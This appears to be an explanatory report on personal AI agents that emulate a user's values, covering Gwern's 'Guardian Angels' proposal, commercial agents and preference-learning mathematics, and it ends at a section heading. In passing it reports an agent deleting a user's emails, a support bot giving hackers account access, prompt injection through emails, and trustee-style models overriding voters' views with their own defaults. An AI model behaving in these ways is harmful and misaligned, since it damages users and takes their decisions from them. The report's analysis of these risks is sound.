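# Personal AI agents that model a user's values and act for them: amplifying or replacing the user

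## What a personal agent is and why people want one

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, using a lasting model of what it has learned about them. It can book travel, answer mail, compare prices or schedule meetings. OpenAI and Meta brought such agents to consumers in 2026. Some researchers want to go further and build agents that reproduce a user's values and judgement closely enough to work, bargain, vote and screen messages in the user's place.

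Suppose a user asks for a flight to a work event next Thursday, but promised weeks ago to attend a parent–teacher meeting that same afternoon. The request doesn't mention the meeting, so a general assistant, meaning a chatbot with a booking tool, searches the fares, picks a sensible one and adds it to the calendar. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why an agent's model of the user has to last. The agent it describes would first look for a later departure, and if neither obligation could be moved, it would raise the conflict with the user.

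Email is harder. Suppose an old colleague writes to ask for a favour. A general assistant drafts a warm, competent reply that almost anyone could have sent. An agent that models its user has to work out whether that user would say yes before drafting a reply.

### Principals and agents

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem arises when their interests differ and the principal cannot fully see what the agent does or knows. For example, a human travel agent who earns commission from a hotel chain has a reason to recommend that chain, and a client who hired the agent to avoid comparing hotels will find it hard to notice the bias. The client can monitor the agent, but that uses up the time delegation was supposed to save. The client can also pay by results, but that works only as far as somebody can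 measure the results.

With a personal agent, the principal is the user. The software has no financial interests of its own, but the company behind it does, and that company may earn more from advertising or longer subscriptions than from serving the user well. One response is to make the agent so similar to the user that their interests hardly differ. This is the central idea of *Guardian Angels* (2025), an essay that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who publishes as Gwern, began in December 2025 and finished in mid-2026. Gwern claims only that this "weakly solves" the problem. A good copy would remove the difference in interests, but the user would still be unable to see most of what the agent does, and would see a smaller share of it as the agent took on more.

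### How a chatbot gets its character

Personal agents run on language models, which developers build in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. To predict the next line of a legal brief or a teenager's diary, it has to learn a lot about how lawyers and teenagers write. The resulting base model can continue text in many voices and has no fixed voice of its own.

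Developers then train the base model into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. Every user gets the same helpful character. Gwern objects that this "preference learning" doesn't capture any actual person's preferences, because it pools the judgements of many raters and treats their disagreements as noise. He cites a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues on a related training method, in which people judging simple summaries disagreed up to 35% of the time.

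A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so in ordinary use it takes in new material only through its context window, the text it can read at one time. This text includes the user's messages, the developer's instructions and any documents the software has fetched. It is gone when the session ends unless the software saves it and supplies it again later. A developer who wants an agent to remember its user can have the software keep notes and put the relevant ones back into the context window. This is inexpensive and easy to inspect, and it lets one model serve everybody. The developer can instead fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further on the user's own data, but must then maintain separate weights, or a separate add-on to shared ones, for each person.

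### The Guardian Angels proposal

Gwern became interested in personal agents partly because of a phone call. Gwern's great-aunt no longer trusted herself to recognise scams, so she had deliberately let her voicemail fill up and now took calls only through her daughter. Gwern expects most people to need similar screening before long, as AI-written fraud improves. Gwern's other motive is work as a writer. Despite having published millions of words for models to learn from, Gwern had never found chatbots very useful for writing, and attributes this to several faults in how developers build them.

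The first is sameness, which Gwern calls mode collapse. Training a model into the assistant character narrows the range of what it will write. Gwern's evidence is that GPT-3 seemed to grasp Gwern's style better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the later model is about a hundred times larger. This is one writer's impression, and Gwern also reports that OpenAI deliberately blocks requests to imitate named authors, so the poor imitation may reflect company policy as well as damage from training.

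Gwern also finds chatbots lazy. When asked for a poem, they write a safe one on a stock theme, and when a user corrects them, they make the smallest change that satisfies the request, without working out what the correction implies about the user's taste. But Gwern has had much better results with prompts that make a model brainstorm, criticise its draft line by line and revise repeatedly, so a large part of the problem seems to be how little computation models use by default.

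A more structural complaint is that models forget what users teach them. If a model's weights are frozen, a user can spend an hour correcting it and see the same mistake the next day. Users learn that teaching the model is a waste of time. Notes help a little, but they take up room in the context window and can have side effects. Gwern mentions an agent that deleted a user's emails after the software compressed its context and lost the instruction to leave them alone.

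The last complaint is that a general assistant can obey the wrong people. It is built to serve anyone, so it has no strong basis for deciding whose instructions count. Text from a stranger's email also enters the same context window as text from the user. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Gwern also points to a Meta support bot that gave hackers access to other people's Instagram accounts when the hackers asked for it.

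Gwern calls the alternative a guardian angel, a personal agent that developers train to emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences. It produces what that person would say or choose, rather than serving them in an assistant's character. The developers start with a model that retains as much variety as possible and train it on the user's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it predicts well what the user would say. When the agent is unsure, it asks the user and trains on the answer through dynamic evaluation, a technique that updates the model's weights during use. The user's own work shifts towards deciding what is worth doing, a position Gwern compares to that of a chief executive or a company board.

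Gwern sets three principles for a personal agent. Enhancement requires the agent to amplify its user and never to replace them for someone else's purposes. Mental sovereignty forbids anyone to design the agent to steer the user in a direction that does not come from the user, and Gwern applies this even to well-meant constraints such as a developer's written constitution for its models. Self-actualization requires the user to keep developing into someone worth emulating, because an agent that copies average, half-formed preferences will only reproduce them. The last two principles are in some tension. An agent that helps a user "become themselves" must have some view of who that is, and under mental sovereignty that view can only come from the user, who may not have one yet.

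Gwern acknowledges that guardian angels do not solve AI alignment in general, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, but argues that they do not have to. A general solution must determine what is good when people disagree, and must keep a system's values stable while the system improves itself far beyond human understanding. A guardian angel can ask its principal what is good, and its values need only drift slowly enough not to matter within one human lifetime. Gwern thinks that such an agent could exceed 99% autonomy by asking frequent questions, though it would not reach 100%, and doubts that it could oversee millions of superintelligent systems.

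All of this is a plan. Gwern gives the essay a confidence rating of "possible", and in summer 2026 was still exploring a first prototype, an off-the-shelf model trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing and chat logs. The essay includes no results from it. Gwern describes the claim that an agent with a fixed identity would resist prompt injection as speculation.

### Earlier versions of the idea

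Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, was building personal agents in the early 1990s. Her 1994 paper *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* described programs that helped with email, meeting schedules and news. They observed what the user did, stored it as examples, and matched each new situation against them. They also learned from the user's corrections and from examples the user gave to train them. Maes argued that trust would grow with the program's competence, because the user could see what it had learned before delegating more to it. These agents learned habits within a single application, but they could not identify the user's reasons for refusing one meeting and accepting another.

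The formal picture came later, with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. They model a person and a robot as two players in a game with a shared reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ stands for what the human cares about. Both players want the same total reward, but only the human knows $\theta$. The robot begins with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these as it watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot can play optimally by tracking just the current state and its current beliefs about $\theta$. They also showed that a person who simply does the task well, as if alone, is in general not giving the best lesson. It can pay to act in a way that makes one's preferences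 easier to read.

An agent that can ask its user questions should do so when guessing would lose more on average than asking. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that its user prefers the early flight, a wrong ticket costs \$100, and answering a question takes attention the user values at \$5. Booking on the guess loses \$30 on average, so the agent should ask. At 97% certainty the expected loss is \$3, so it should book. Gwern adopts this framework, with the principal as an oracle that defines the reward and answers questions about possible actions. The framework's weak point is its assumption that the human knows $\theta$, since people often find out what they want only after they see the options, and sometimes later.

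### What is on sale in December 2026

OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. Consumers at first needed a \$100-a-month plan to use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company extended access to the \$20 plan on December 2. Gwern thinks a proper guardian angel should cost more than \$1,000 a month. A dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. It has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

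The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly domestic. A dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now \$300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The journalist John Voorhees, who tried a dot in its first week, found that it could at first access only its own virtual machine and asked for each further permission when a task required it. He found these requests well paced and natural (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI's Dots*). But the requests are only about access, so a user can answer many of them without revealing much about what matters to them.

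OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with ChatGPT's memory of its user and adds to that memory as it works. The memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It used to be a list of separate facts, which went stale. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also used a background process it calls dreaming to curate memories from chat history. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the current result as a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Gwern's jibe that chatbot memory amounts to snippets like "lives in San Francisco" is therefore out of date for this product.

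Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, but the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved fact completely, users have to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any copies in files or connected apps.

Meta's Muse also pursues goals over time, through connected apps and a persistent browser, and Wu and colleagues report that it seeks permission before it sends messages or makes purchases. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Booth, TIME, 2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions have it map users and their contacts, including people who have never used Muse, and share anonymized insights across its system. According to *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (Tech Times, 2026), WIRED found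 that the instructions call for hourly updates to a page on each person in the user's life, covering relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen the connection. This information is useful for booking a dinner with friends, but the friends had no say in its collection.

Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install and run themselves, configure the agent's identity more explicitly. Wu and colleagues cite it as typical of systems where the user writes down values and constraints, rules for memory, and the tools the agent may use.

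These products keep a description of the user and give relevant parts of it to a model with an assistant's character. Judging by OpenAI's description of its memory system, the company doesn't train a private copy of the model for each user. If personal account holders leave the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may train on their chats, but as the name suggests, that training goes into the model everyone shares. OpenAI's marketing claims more than this, with a section of *Introducing dots* headed "Dots are an extension of you". With the colleague's email, a dot could look up that the user is busy in March and likes short replies, whereas a guardian angel would try to reach the decision the user would make. It is unclear how much this difference matters in practice, since a strong model with a detailed enough profile might predict most of a person's choices without any change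 to its weights.

### Amplification and replacement

Gwern's slogan is that the agent should amplify its principal, the user, and not replace them. In this report, amplification means that the user achieves more of what they want while still setting the goals. Replacement means that the agent's output or judgement takes the place of the user's, either for someone else's benefit or by default. Wu and colleagues similarly say that an agent should protect the user's ability to set and revise goals, choose which decisions to delegate, and change course when circumstances change.

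The pressure to replace the user comes from arithmetic as much as from anyone's intentions. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a person must handle a tenth of the work, AI agents can speed up the job at most tenfold, however many there are. Gwern infers that a programmer who reviews the output of ten AI agents will lose out to ten thousand agents that need no reviewer, and that employers will remove the reviewer as soon as they can. That seems right where an employer is buying output and does not care who produces it. The argument is much weaker where the goals are the user's own, because some of them, such as keeping up a friendship, require the user to take part.

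An agent can replace its user by default even when no employer is involved. A user who approves every draft reply, and after a few months stops reading them, has handed over a judgement without deciding to. This can happen even if the agent is the same one that amplified the user in the first week and sends the same replies.

Amplification can do harm too. Gwern argues that a guardian angel must be able to say whatever its principal would say, including things that are "profane, heretical, weird, or rude", and that the principal's ethics are not the developer's problem. An agent built this way for someone who harasses strangers would help them harass more strangers, in their own voice and at any hour. Most users don't harass strangers, but they do have bad habits, grudges and mistaken beliefs, and a faithful agent would act on those too.

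## Deciding what the agent should copy

A person's habits, instructions and considered opinions often conflict, and a faithful agent could copy any of them. Which one it copies determines whether it acts on the user's bad habits.

### Behaviour, stated wishes and reflection

Past behaviour is the easiest of these to collect, since a phone or a mailbox already holds years of it. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users state directly, from implicit ones, which an agent infers from behaviour and context. An agent can predict what a user will do and still infer the wrong preference. In a discussion of Gwern's proposal on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a commenter who had tried fine-tuning models to match their own behaviour imagined an agent that deletes a project from its user's computer because it predicts the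 user will never finish it. The user still wanted the files, even if the prediction was accurate.

Stated wishes need less guesswork, and the user can correct them. But people say different things at different times, and on many subjects they have no settled view. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a Stanford class in which thirty students trained agents to vote on shareholder proposals for them. On many issues, the students did not know what they thought.

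The third candidate is what the user would want on reflection, with more information, more time and a calmer mind. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this idea to "extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a target for AI in general. Nobody has a record of what they would want on reflection, so an agent has to estimate it. Forethought's research note *Design Sketches* (2026) suggests asking people a few days later whether something was worth their time, with an occasional longer interview. It also acknowledges that a good system needs data about long-term preferences, which may be hard to collect without such a system.

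In the Stanford class, one agent summed up its student's answers as wanting transparency rather than restrictions. He had never put it that way, and he thought it was exactly right. Hall and colleagues write that at other times it felt more as if Claude, the model behind the agents, was doing the thinking for them. A user may find it hard to tell these two experiences apart.

Another LessWrong commenter asked Gwern what a guardian angel should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. Suppose she has bet every Saturday for a year. In January she told her agent to hold her to \$50 a month. One Saturday in March, with the \$50 already gone, she asks it for the best odds on the evening's match.

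An agent that copies her behaviour finds the odds and may have the bet ready before she asks. If she usually doubles her stake after a loss, so does the agent. An agent that follows her stated wishes must choose between her latest instruction, which means placing the bet, and her January rule, which means refusing and reminding her why she made it. Neither policy is safe in general, because people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. An agent that aims at her reflective wishes might suggest waiting until morning, offer to block the betting site, or bring up treatment. For someone who isn't addicted and enjoys a small bet at the weekend, the same response would be meddling. More data about her Saturdays would improve the first agent's predictions, but it wouldn't help a developer decide which of the three to build.

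### Emulating the user or configuring an assistant

A developer also has to choose between emulating the user and configuring an assistant. An emulation has the user's tastes and impulses built in, while a configured assistant has its own standards and treats the user's wishes as information. A faithful emulation of the bettor on a Saturday night reproduces her craving, while an assistant can have a record of the craving without acting on it. With either design, the developer still has to decide what to copy. The developer could try to emulate her as she is on a calm Sunday morning, or configure an assistant to do whatever she usually does.

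Gwern argues for emulation by claiming that a guardian angel is "by definition, allied with its principal", because it shares the principal's values and goals. This argument depends on Gwern's view that a person is their personality, values and preferences, not their memories, body or brain. If a model captures all of those traits, its user can trust it as much as they trust themselves.

Another, more practical argument for imitating a particular person is that it is easier than aligning AI in general, because that person can supply the right answer after each mistake. Gwern points to methods with mathematical bounds on regret, the total loss from an agent's choices compared with the best policy available to it. But when the method is imitation, the bounds treat the person's own answers as correct, so they would hold just as well for an agent that accurately copied the bettor's choices on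 a Saturday night.

Two commenters replying to Gwern on LessWrong described different experiences of having language models imitate people, though neither gave measurements. One found the models most useful as thinking partners when they imitated the commenter or other people. The other, who had simulated many personalities, found that the model's default character remained noticeable in all of them.

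A third commenter defended the configured assistant, arguing that researchers can focus alignment work on a single personality and then adapt it to each user, whereas emulation creates a new personality for every customer. Forethought has a similar design, also called a guardian angel. It would run on top of a person's mail, chat and documents and look for signs that the user is tired or rushed. If the user were about to do something risky, unkind or contrary to their stated values, it would respond in proportion, with a visual cue, a question or an explicit warning. One suggested starting point is a plugin that catches angry emails and proposes a cooling-off period. The design aims for what users will later endorse rather than trying to copy them. Forethought expects some people to find it paternalistic.

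### The copy as a rival

The commenter who defended the assistant also denied that a copy is an ally by definition. Many preferences refer to the person who has them, and copying may leave them pointing at the copy. To see how, write $V(w, i)$ for how good a state of the world $w$ is from the position of person $i$. The user, $u$, wants

$$V(w, u)$$

to be high. A copy, $c$, that reproduces the function $V$ but puts itself in the user's place will pursue

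$$V(w, c).$$

The two agree on anything that doesn't depend on $i$, such as whether poems should rhyme or whether carbon emissions should fall, but they disagree about who gets the money, the credit or a friend's company. A Hacker News commenter discussing Gwern's essay joked that the twin would come to see its user as an inefficient version of itself that was using up its tokens.

This is a remote worry for current products. When an agent drafts "I'd love to come" in a user's email, everybody understands that "I" means the user, and the agent has no friendships of its own to protect. The objection is stronger for an agent that runs for years with its own memory and computing budget. A faithful copy would also react as its user would to working around the clock for somebody else, and most people would react badly.

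Developers could train the agent to treat the user $u$, and never itself, as the person its preferences are about. But the user's emails can't teach it this, because the user didn't write them as anyone's copy. Developers would have to add separate training, which would make the agent partly a configured assistant. That may be a good design, but the agent's loyalty would come from the added training rather than from being a copy, and developers would have to test that training.

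### Better than the original

Gwern wants a guardian angel to learn to produce its principal's outputs "but with higher quality", rather than be an exact copy. The same LessWrong commenter replied that this phrase passes over nearly all of the alignment problem. If developers could make an emulation of a human smarter while keeping it on the original's side and not corrupting its values, they would already have come close to solving alignment.

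I think the objection is right about some improvements and too harsh about others.

Sometimes higher quality just means more work towards a goal the user has set. Gwern had an idea for a writing exercise but lacked the patience to carry it out, and chatbots could do it with suitable prompting. Such help is fairly safe because the user chose the task and can judge the result. Gwern's plan for essays includes time for that judgement, with up to three essays a day and about 160 minutes to produce, read and criticise each one.

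Higher quality can also mean better choices, and then somebody has to decide what counts as better. A higher-quality copy of the bettor might be a more skilled gambler or a person who has quit. Training a model to predict her doesn't settle which one to build, since she is neither. Any further training needs a score to maximise, and choosing that score again requires deciding what to copy. Reviewing the output also helps less here, because the results of a career change or a large loan may take years to appear.

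Another commenter told Gwern that imitating users without improving on them works against amplification, because people gain most from a partner that is good at what they are bad at. A user who forgets deadlines gains little from an agent that forgets them too. Others in the thread wanted an agent that would challenge their blind spots, and one proposed a "Guardian Devil" to argue against the user's plans. A close emulation would do this poorly, since it would share the user's blind spots.

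### Desires that conflict and change

The commenter who raised the betting case gave Gwern two more, a person losing their faith and a person ending a marriage. Each would want help staying committed at first and help leaving later. An agent trained on ten years of a believer's email would learn mostly from what she wrote while she still believed. If it keeps organising her week around church, it favours her old commitment over her doubts. If it picks up on her doubts and recommends books about them, it may speed up a change she hasn't chosen. An agent could even decide the outcome, for example by drafting affectionate messages that keep a failing marriage going. The commenter appealed to self-determination theory, a psychological theory that defines autonomy as feeling that you are the author of your actions, not just getting the option you asked for.

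Gwern's answer is again to ask the principal, and to let the agent's values drift only slowly over one lifetime. This answer is stronger than it first looks, because the agent can ask the believer whether she wants help staying, help leaving or no help, rather than decide for her whether she should stay. It can also leave the difficult messages to her. Frequent questions also stop small errors from building up. A LessWrong reply to the commenter added that users could set general rules for their own agents, and that an agent should refine its model of its user only with the user's knowledge and consent.

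But the answer depends on when the agent asks. The bettor will give one reply on Saturday night and another on Sunday morning, and asking her more often won't settle which one the agent should follow. She could decide in advance which reply counts. For example, she could let herself lower her betting limit at once but raise it only after a day's wait. This seems the best arrangement available, because it relies on her own judgement and still lets her change her mind. However, it only covers dangers she can foresee, and few people plan for events like their own divorce.

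Slow drift is also hard to detect if the user drifts too. Suppose an agent's suggestions gradually make its user more combative, and it then trains on her combative emails. Its choices will match hers as closely as before, so a test of fidelity, which measures that match, won't detect the drift. People can also change a great deal within one lifetime, sometimes converting or divorcing several times.

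### Obedience or judgement

Politicians debated this question long before AI agents existed. Bristol elected Edmund Burke to Parliament alongside a colleague who thought voters should be able to give their members binding instructions. Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) rejected this. He agreed that a member should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always put their interests before his own. But he also told them, "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and argued that a member who gives up that judgment to his constituents' opinion betrays them. He reasoned that making laws requires deliberation, and that under binding instructions, voters perhaps three hundred miles from the discussion would decide before it took place.

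Burke also conceded that if government were simply a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. Much of what a personal agent handles is a matter of will in this sense, such as whom its user sees on Friday or whether she keeps attending church. Burke's reasoning favours obedience in these cases, and judgement where the agent has read something the user hasn't, such as the small print of a contract. Even then, the agent can usually report what it found and let the user decide, whereas Burke couldn't consult Bristol's voters in the middle of a debate. The voters could, however, refuse to re-elect him. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, he had caused so much discontent by 1780 that he could not win again, and he withdrew and accepted a safe seat from a patron.

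Political theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate, and one who uses independent judgement a trustee. Fulay and colleagues tested language models in both roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred imaginary American voters, and then had four models vote for them on policy proposals. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well each vote would serve that voter. In one version it gave a "yes" vote a score $u_t$ from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added these up as

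$$U_{\text{yes}}(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t .$$

They did the same for "no" and took the higher total. With $\alpha$ near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On contested issues, trustees that gave heavy weight to the long term voted more like the models' defaults, meaning how the models vote when representing nobody in particular, than delegates did. GPT-4o matched its own default on 63% of votes as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Votes for Republican profiles matched the models' defaults 19% of the time under delegates and nearly 62% under trustees, while the figure for Democratic profiles fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Votes for profiles with incomes under \$50,000 also shifted much more than votes for those with incomes over \$100,000.

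Fulay and colleagues also found a benefit: trustees moved closer to expert consensus on subjects such as vaccination and carbon emissions. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on those subjects. The trustees may therefore have been following the models' defaults in both cases, with good results only where those defaults were sound. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether they felt well served. Still, the result supports Gwern's suspicion of assistants that judge on a user's behalf, because a trustee needs some view of what is good for the user and a general model already comes with one.

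### Acting for someone who cannot decide

Doctors and relatives regularly make decisions for patients who cannot make their own. The American Medical Association tells physicians to help a patient's surrogate use substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. The evidence includes the patient's recorded preferences, their views about how life should be lived, and their attitudes to suffering and particular procedures. The surrogate turns to the patient's best interests only when nobody knows or can reasonably infer the patient's preferences and values, and then considers the pain an intervention causes, its likely benefit, any resulting impairment, and quality of life as the patient experiences it. A physician should consult an ethics committee if they think a decision is clearly not what the patient would have wanted or mainly serves the surrogate.

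In England and Wales, by contrast, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires every decision made on behalf of a person who lacks capacity to be in that person's best interests. This is an objective test, not substituted judgement (*Mental Capacity Act 2005*, explanatory notes).

 

The decision-maker still has to consider the person's wishes, beliefs and values, but no factor automatically takes priority. Past and present wishes both count, even for someone with dementia, though a carefully considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight. An emulation trained mainly on old email would give past wishes far more weight than this approach does.

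Both standards apply to people who can't decide for themselves, but the bettor can. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an unwise decision is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity. Someone who holds a lasting power of attorney over a person's welfare may use it only when that person lacks capacity, or when the holder reasonably believes so. The person can revoke it at any time while they still have capacity. These rules would not justify an agent overruling a user merely for being foolish.

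The Act's more useful lesson is that a decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, in case the decision can wait. A personal agent's user is usually only asleep or in a meeting, so the agent should wait if it can. If it can't, substituted judgement is the natural standard, provided the agent is good at guessing what the user would choose. Even close relatives may not be. One LessWrong commenter suggested to Gwern that each agent should copy only part of a person and hold something like a limited power of attorney. The agent that did the shopping could not then agree to a legal settlement.

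### What the agent owes to other people

Burke thought a member of Parliament should refuse to advance a local interest that was plainly opposed to the good of the whole country. A personal agent is closer to what he called an advocate, so it may reasonably favour its user. But human advocates have limits too. A lawyer can argue forcefully for a rude client but can't help the client commit fraud.

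Gwern argues that an agent should be as rude as its user, because whenever it softens what the user would say, the emulation fails and the user learns to distrust it. This is persuasive for opinions and manners, since an outspoken atheist has little use for an agent that will only draft tactful remarks about God. But it doesn't follow that the agent should copy everything its user does to other people. On Hacker News, one reader of Gwern's essay asked what would happen if someone trained a guardian angel on a successful scammer. Another replied that the principles did seem to include amplifying a scammer's scamming, along with everyone else's ability to avoid scams, and that fixing all values centrally would just produce today's chatbots. But a central rule against fraud doesn't require fixing all values, and agents could still follow their users' religious views and taste in poetry.

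Gwern demands freedom for the principal "inside the privacy of a GA" but allows that developers' constitutions may have their place elsewhere, which is compatible with such a rule. A developer could let the agent draft or discuss anything in private, and limit what it sends, buys or signs. One LessWrong commenter suggested that companies build firm prohibitions into the agents they sell. Each company would then decide what to prohibit, and could expand a list that began with fraud and threats to include whatever embarrassed the company. Such additions would be easier to notice if the list were short and published.

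Some harms to others are legal. Forethought concedes that people can make decisions they fully endorse that are bad for the world, but still thinks it better overall if people decide well by their own standards. The bettor's husband might disagree if she bets money from their joint account, and his claim to that money doesn't depend on what she would want on reflection.

An agent can also make conduct that people tolerate from one another harmful by doing much more of it. A man who writes one rude letter a week to his local council is a nuisance, but an agent that sends a thousand could stop the office from working, even if each letter is exactly what he would have written. In cases like this, limiting the volume would protect other people better than limiting the tone, and it would not restrict the opinions he can express.

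## Asking the user the right questions

An agent can learn a good deal about its user from records of past behaviour at first, but daily life is repetitive, so after a while it learns very little more. Seeing a woman take the 7:40 train to work two hundred times a year doesn't show it whether she would pay \$100 to avoid a layover, lend money to a cousin or turn down a promotion to stay near her parents, because nobody has offered her those choices.

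Gwern suggests that lifelogging, or recording as much of one's life as possible, might help to start a guardian angel quickly or keep it up to date. But people spend little of their time doing unusual things or examining their preferences, so Gwern favours active learning, in which the agent chooses its next question by how much it expects to learn from the answer.

An agent can learn a user's preferences much faster if it chooses what to ask. Suppose it wants to find the most a traveller would pay to avoid a layover, and the figure lies between \$0 and \$640. If the agent relies on her past bookings, it has to wait for fares that happen to differ by about the right amount. If it can ask, it starts with \$320, moves to \$160 or \$480 depending on her answer, and keeps halving the range, so six answers narrow it to \$10. Gwern expects a similar gain when an agent learns about a person in general.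 With randomly collected examples, the error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as much data, whereas well-chosen questions can shrink it exponentially. The layover is the best case, though, because it involves a single number and assumes the traveller always answers correctly. Most preferences have many parts, and people answer inconsistently.

### Updating on an answer

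As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a probability for each thing its user might want. Suppose it assigns these probabilities to what a traveller cares about most: price 0.4, speed 0.3, comfort 0.2, and collecting points with her usual airline 0.1. It asks whether she would pay \$100 more for a non-stop flight on a different airline. She should say no if she cares most about price or points, and yes if she cares most about speed or comfort.

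The agent then updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(y \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')},$$

where $\theta$ is a possible set of preferences, $y$ is the answer, and $P(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a person with those preferences gives that answer. If she says no, the update depends on how far the agent can rely on her answer:

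| What she cares about most | Before asking | After a fully reliable "no" | After a "no", if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Speed | 0.30 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Comfort | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Points | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The agent also needs some way of estimating $P(y \mid \theta)$. When the user is choosing between two options, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score $u$, and the probability that the user picks option $a$ over option $b$ is

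$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

If the scores are equal, she is equally likely to pick either option. With a gap of 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time, and with a gap of about 2.2, she picks it 90% of the time, which matches the error rate in the table's last column. In this model, people answer least reliably when they hardly care which option they get. An agent therefore learns most from a pair of options where one hypothesis strongly favours $a$ and another strongly favours $b$.

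### Measuring what a question would teach

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the agent's initial uncertainty about the traveller comes to 1.85 bits. The expected information gain of a question $x$ is the amount by which its answer will reduce that uncertainty on average. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

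$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, x)]\big] = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta, x)]\big].$$

The left-hand version compares the agent's uncertainty about the user before and after the answer. If the answer is reliable, a "no" leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty and a "yes" leaves 0.97. The two answers are equally likely, so on average 0.85 bits remain and the question yields 1 bit of information.

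The right-hand version is often easier to calculate. It is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew what the user wanted. The two answers to the traveller's question are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If 10% of answers are wrong, 0.47 bits of that is noise, and the question yields only about 0.53 bits. A question that everyone answers the same way, such as whether she would like the same seat for less money, yields nothing. The same calculation shows why watching her commute teaches the agent little. If it is 98% sure that she will take the 7:40 tomorrow, it can learn at most 0.14 bits on average by watching her.

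*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a guessing game in which the player knows that the mystery person is a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European yields about 0.80 bits, because the question splits the candidates evenly and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal yields 0.01 bits, because the player can't predict the answer and would hardly do better knowing that the man was Barack Obama.

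### When an answer changes nothing

Information gain treats all bits alike, but a user benefits from an answer only if it changes something the agent does. The value of a question is the improvement it brings to the agent's best choice $a$, where $U$ is how good the result is for the user:

$$\mathrm{Value}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)].$$

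Suppose the agent must choose between a cheap flight with a layover and a non-stop one, and the wrong choice leaves the traveller \$60 worse off in money or annoyance. If the agent guesses, she loses \$30 on average. Asking her saves all of that if her answers are reliable. If 10% of them are wrong, she still loses \$6 on average, so asking saves \$24. That error rate removes nearly half of the information in her answer but only a fifth of the value of asking.

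Suppose that only one flight arrives before her meeting. The agent will book it whatever she says, so the question is worth nothing for this trip, even though her answer still yields a full bit. A question that yields little information can still be worth asking when it concerns a rare but serious possibility. An agent that orders dinner should ask about a severe nut allergy even if there is only a 2% chance that the user has one and asking yields just 0.14 bits.

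### Language models as interviewers

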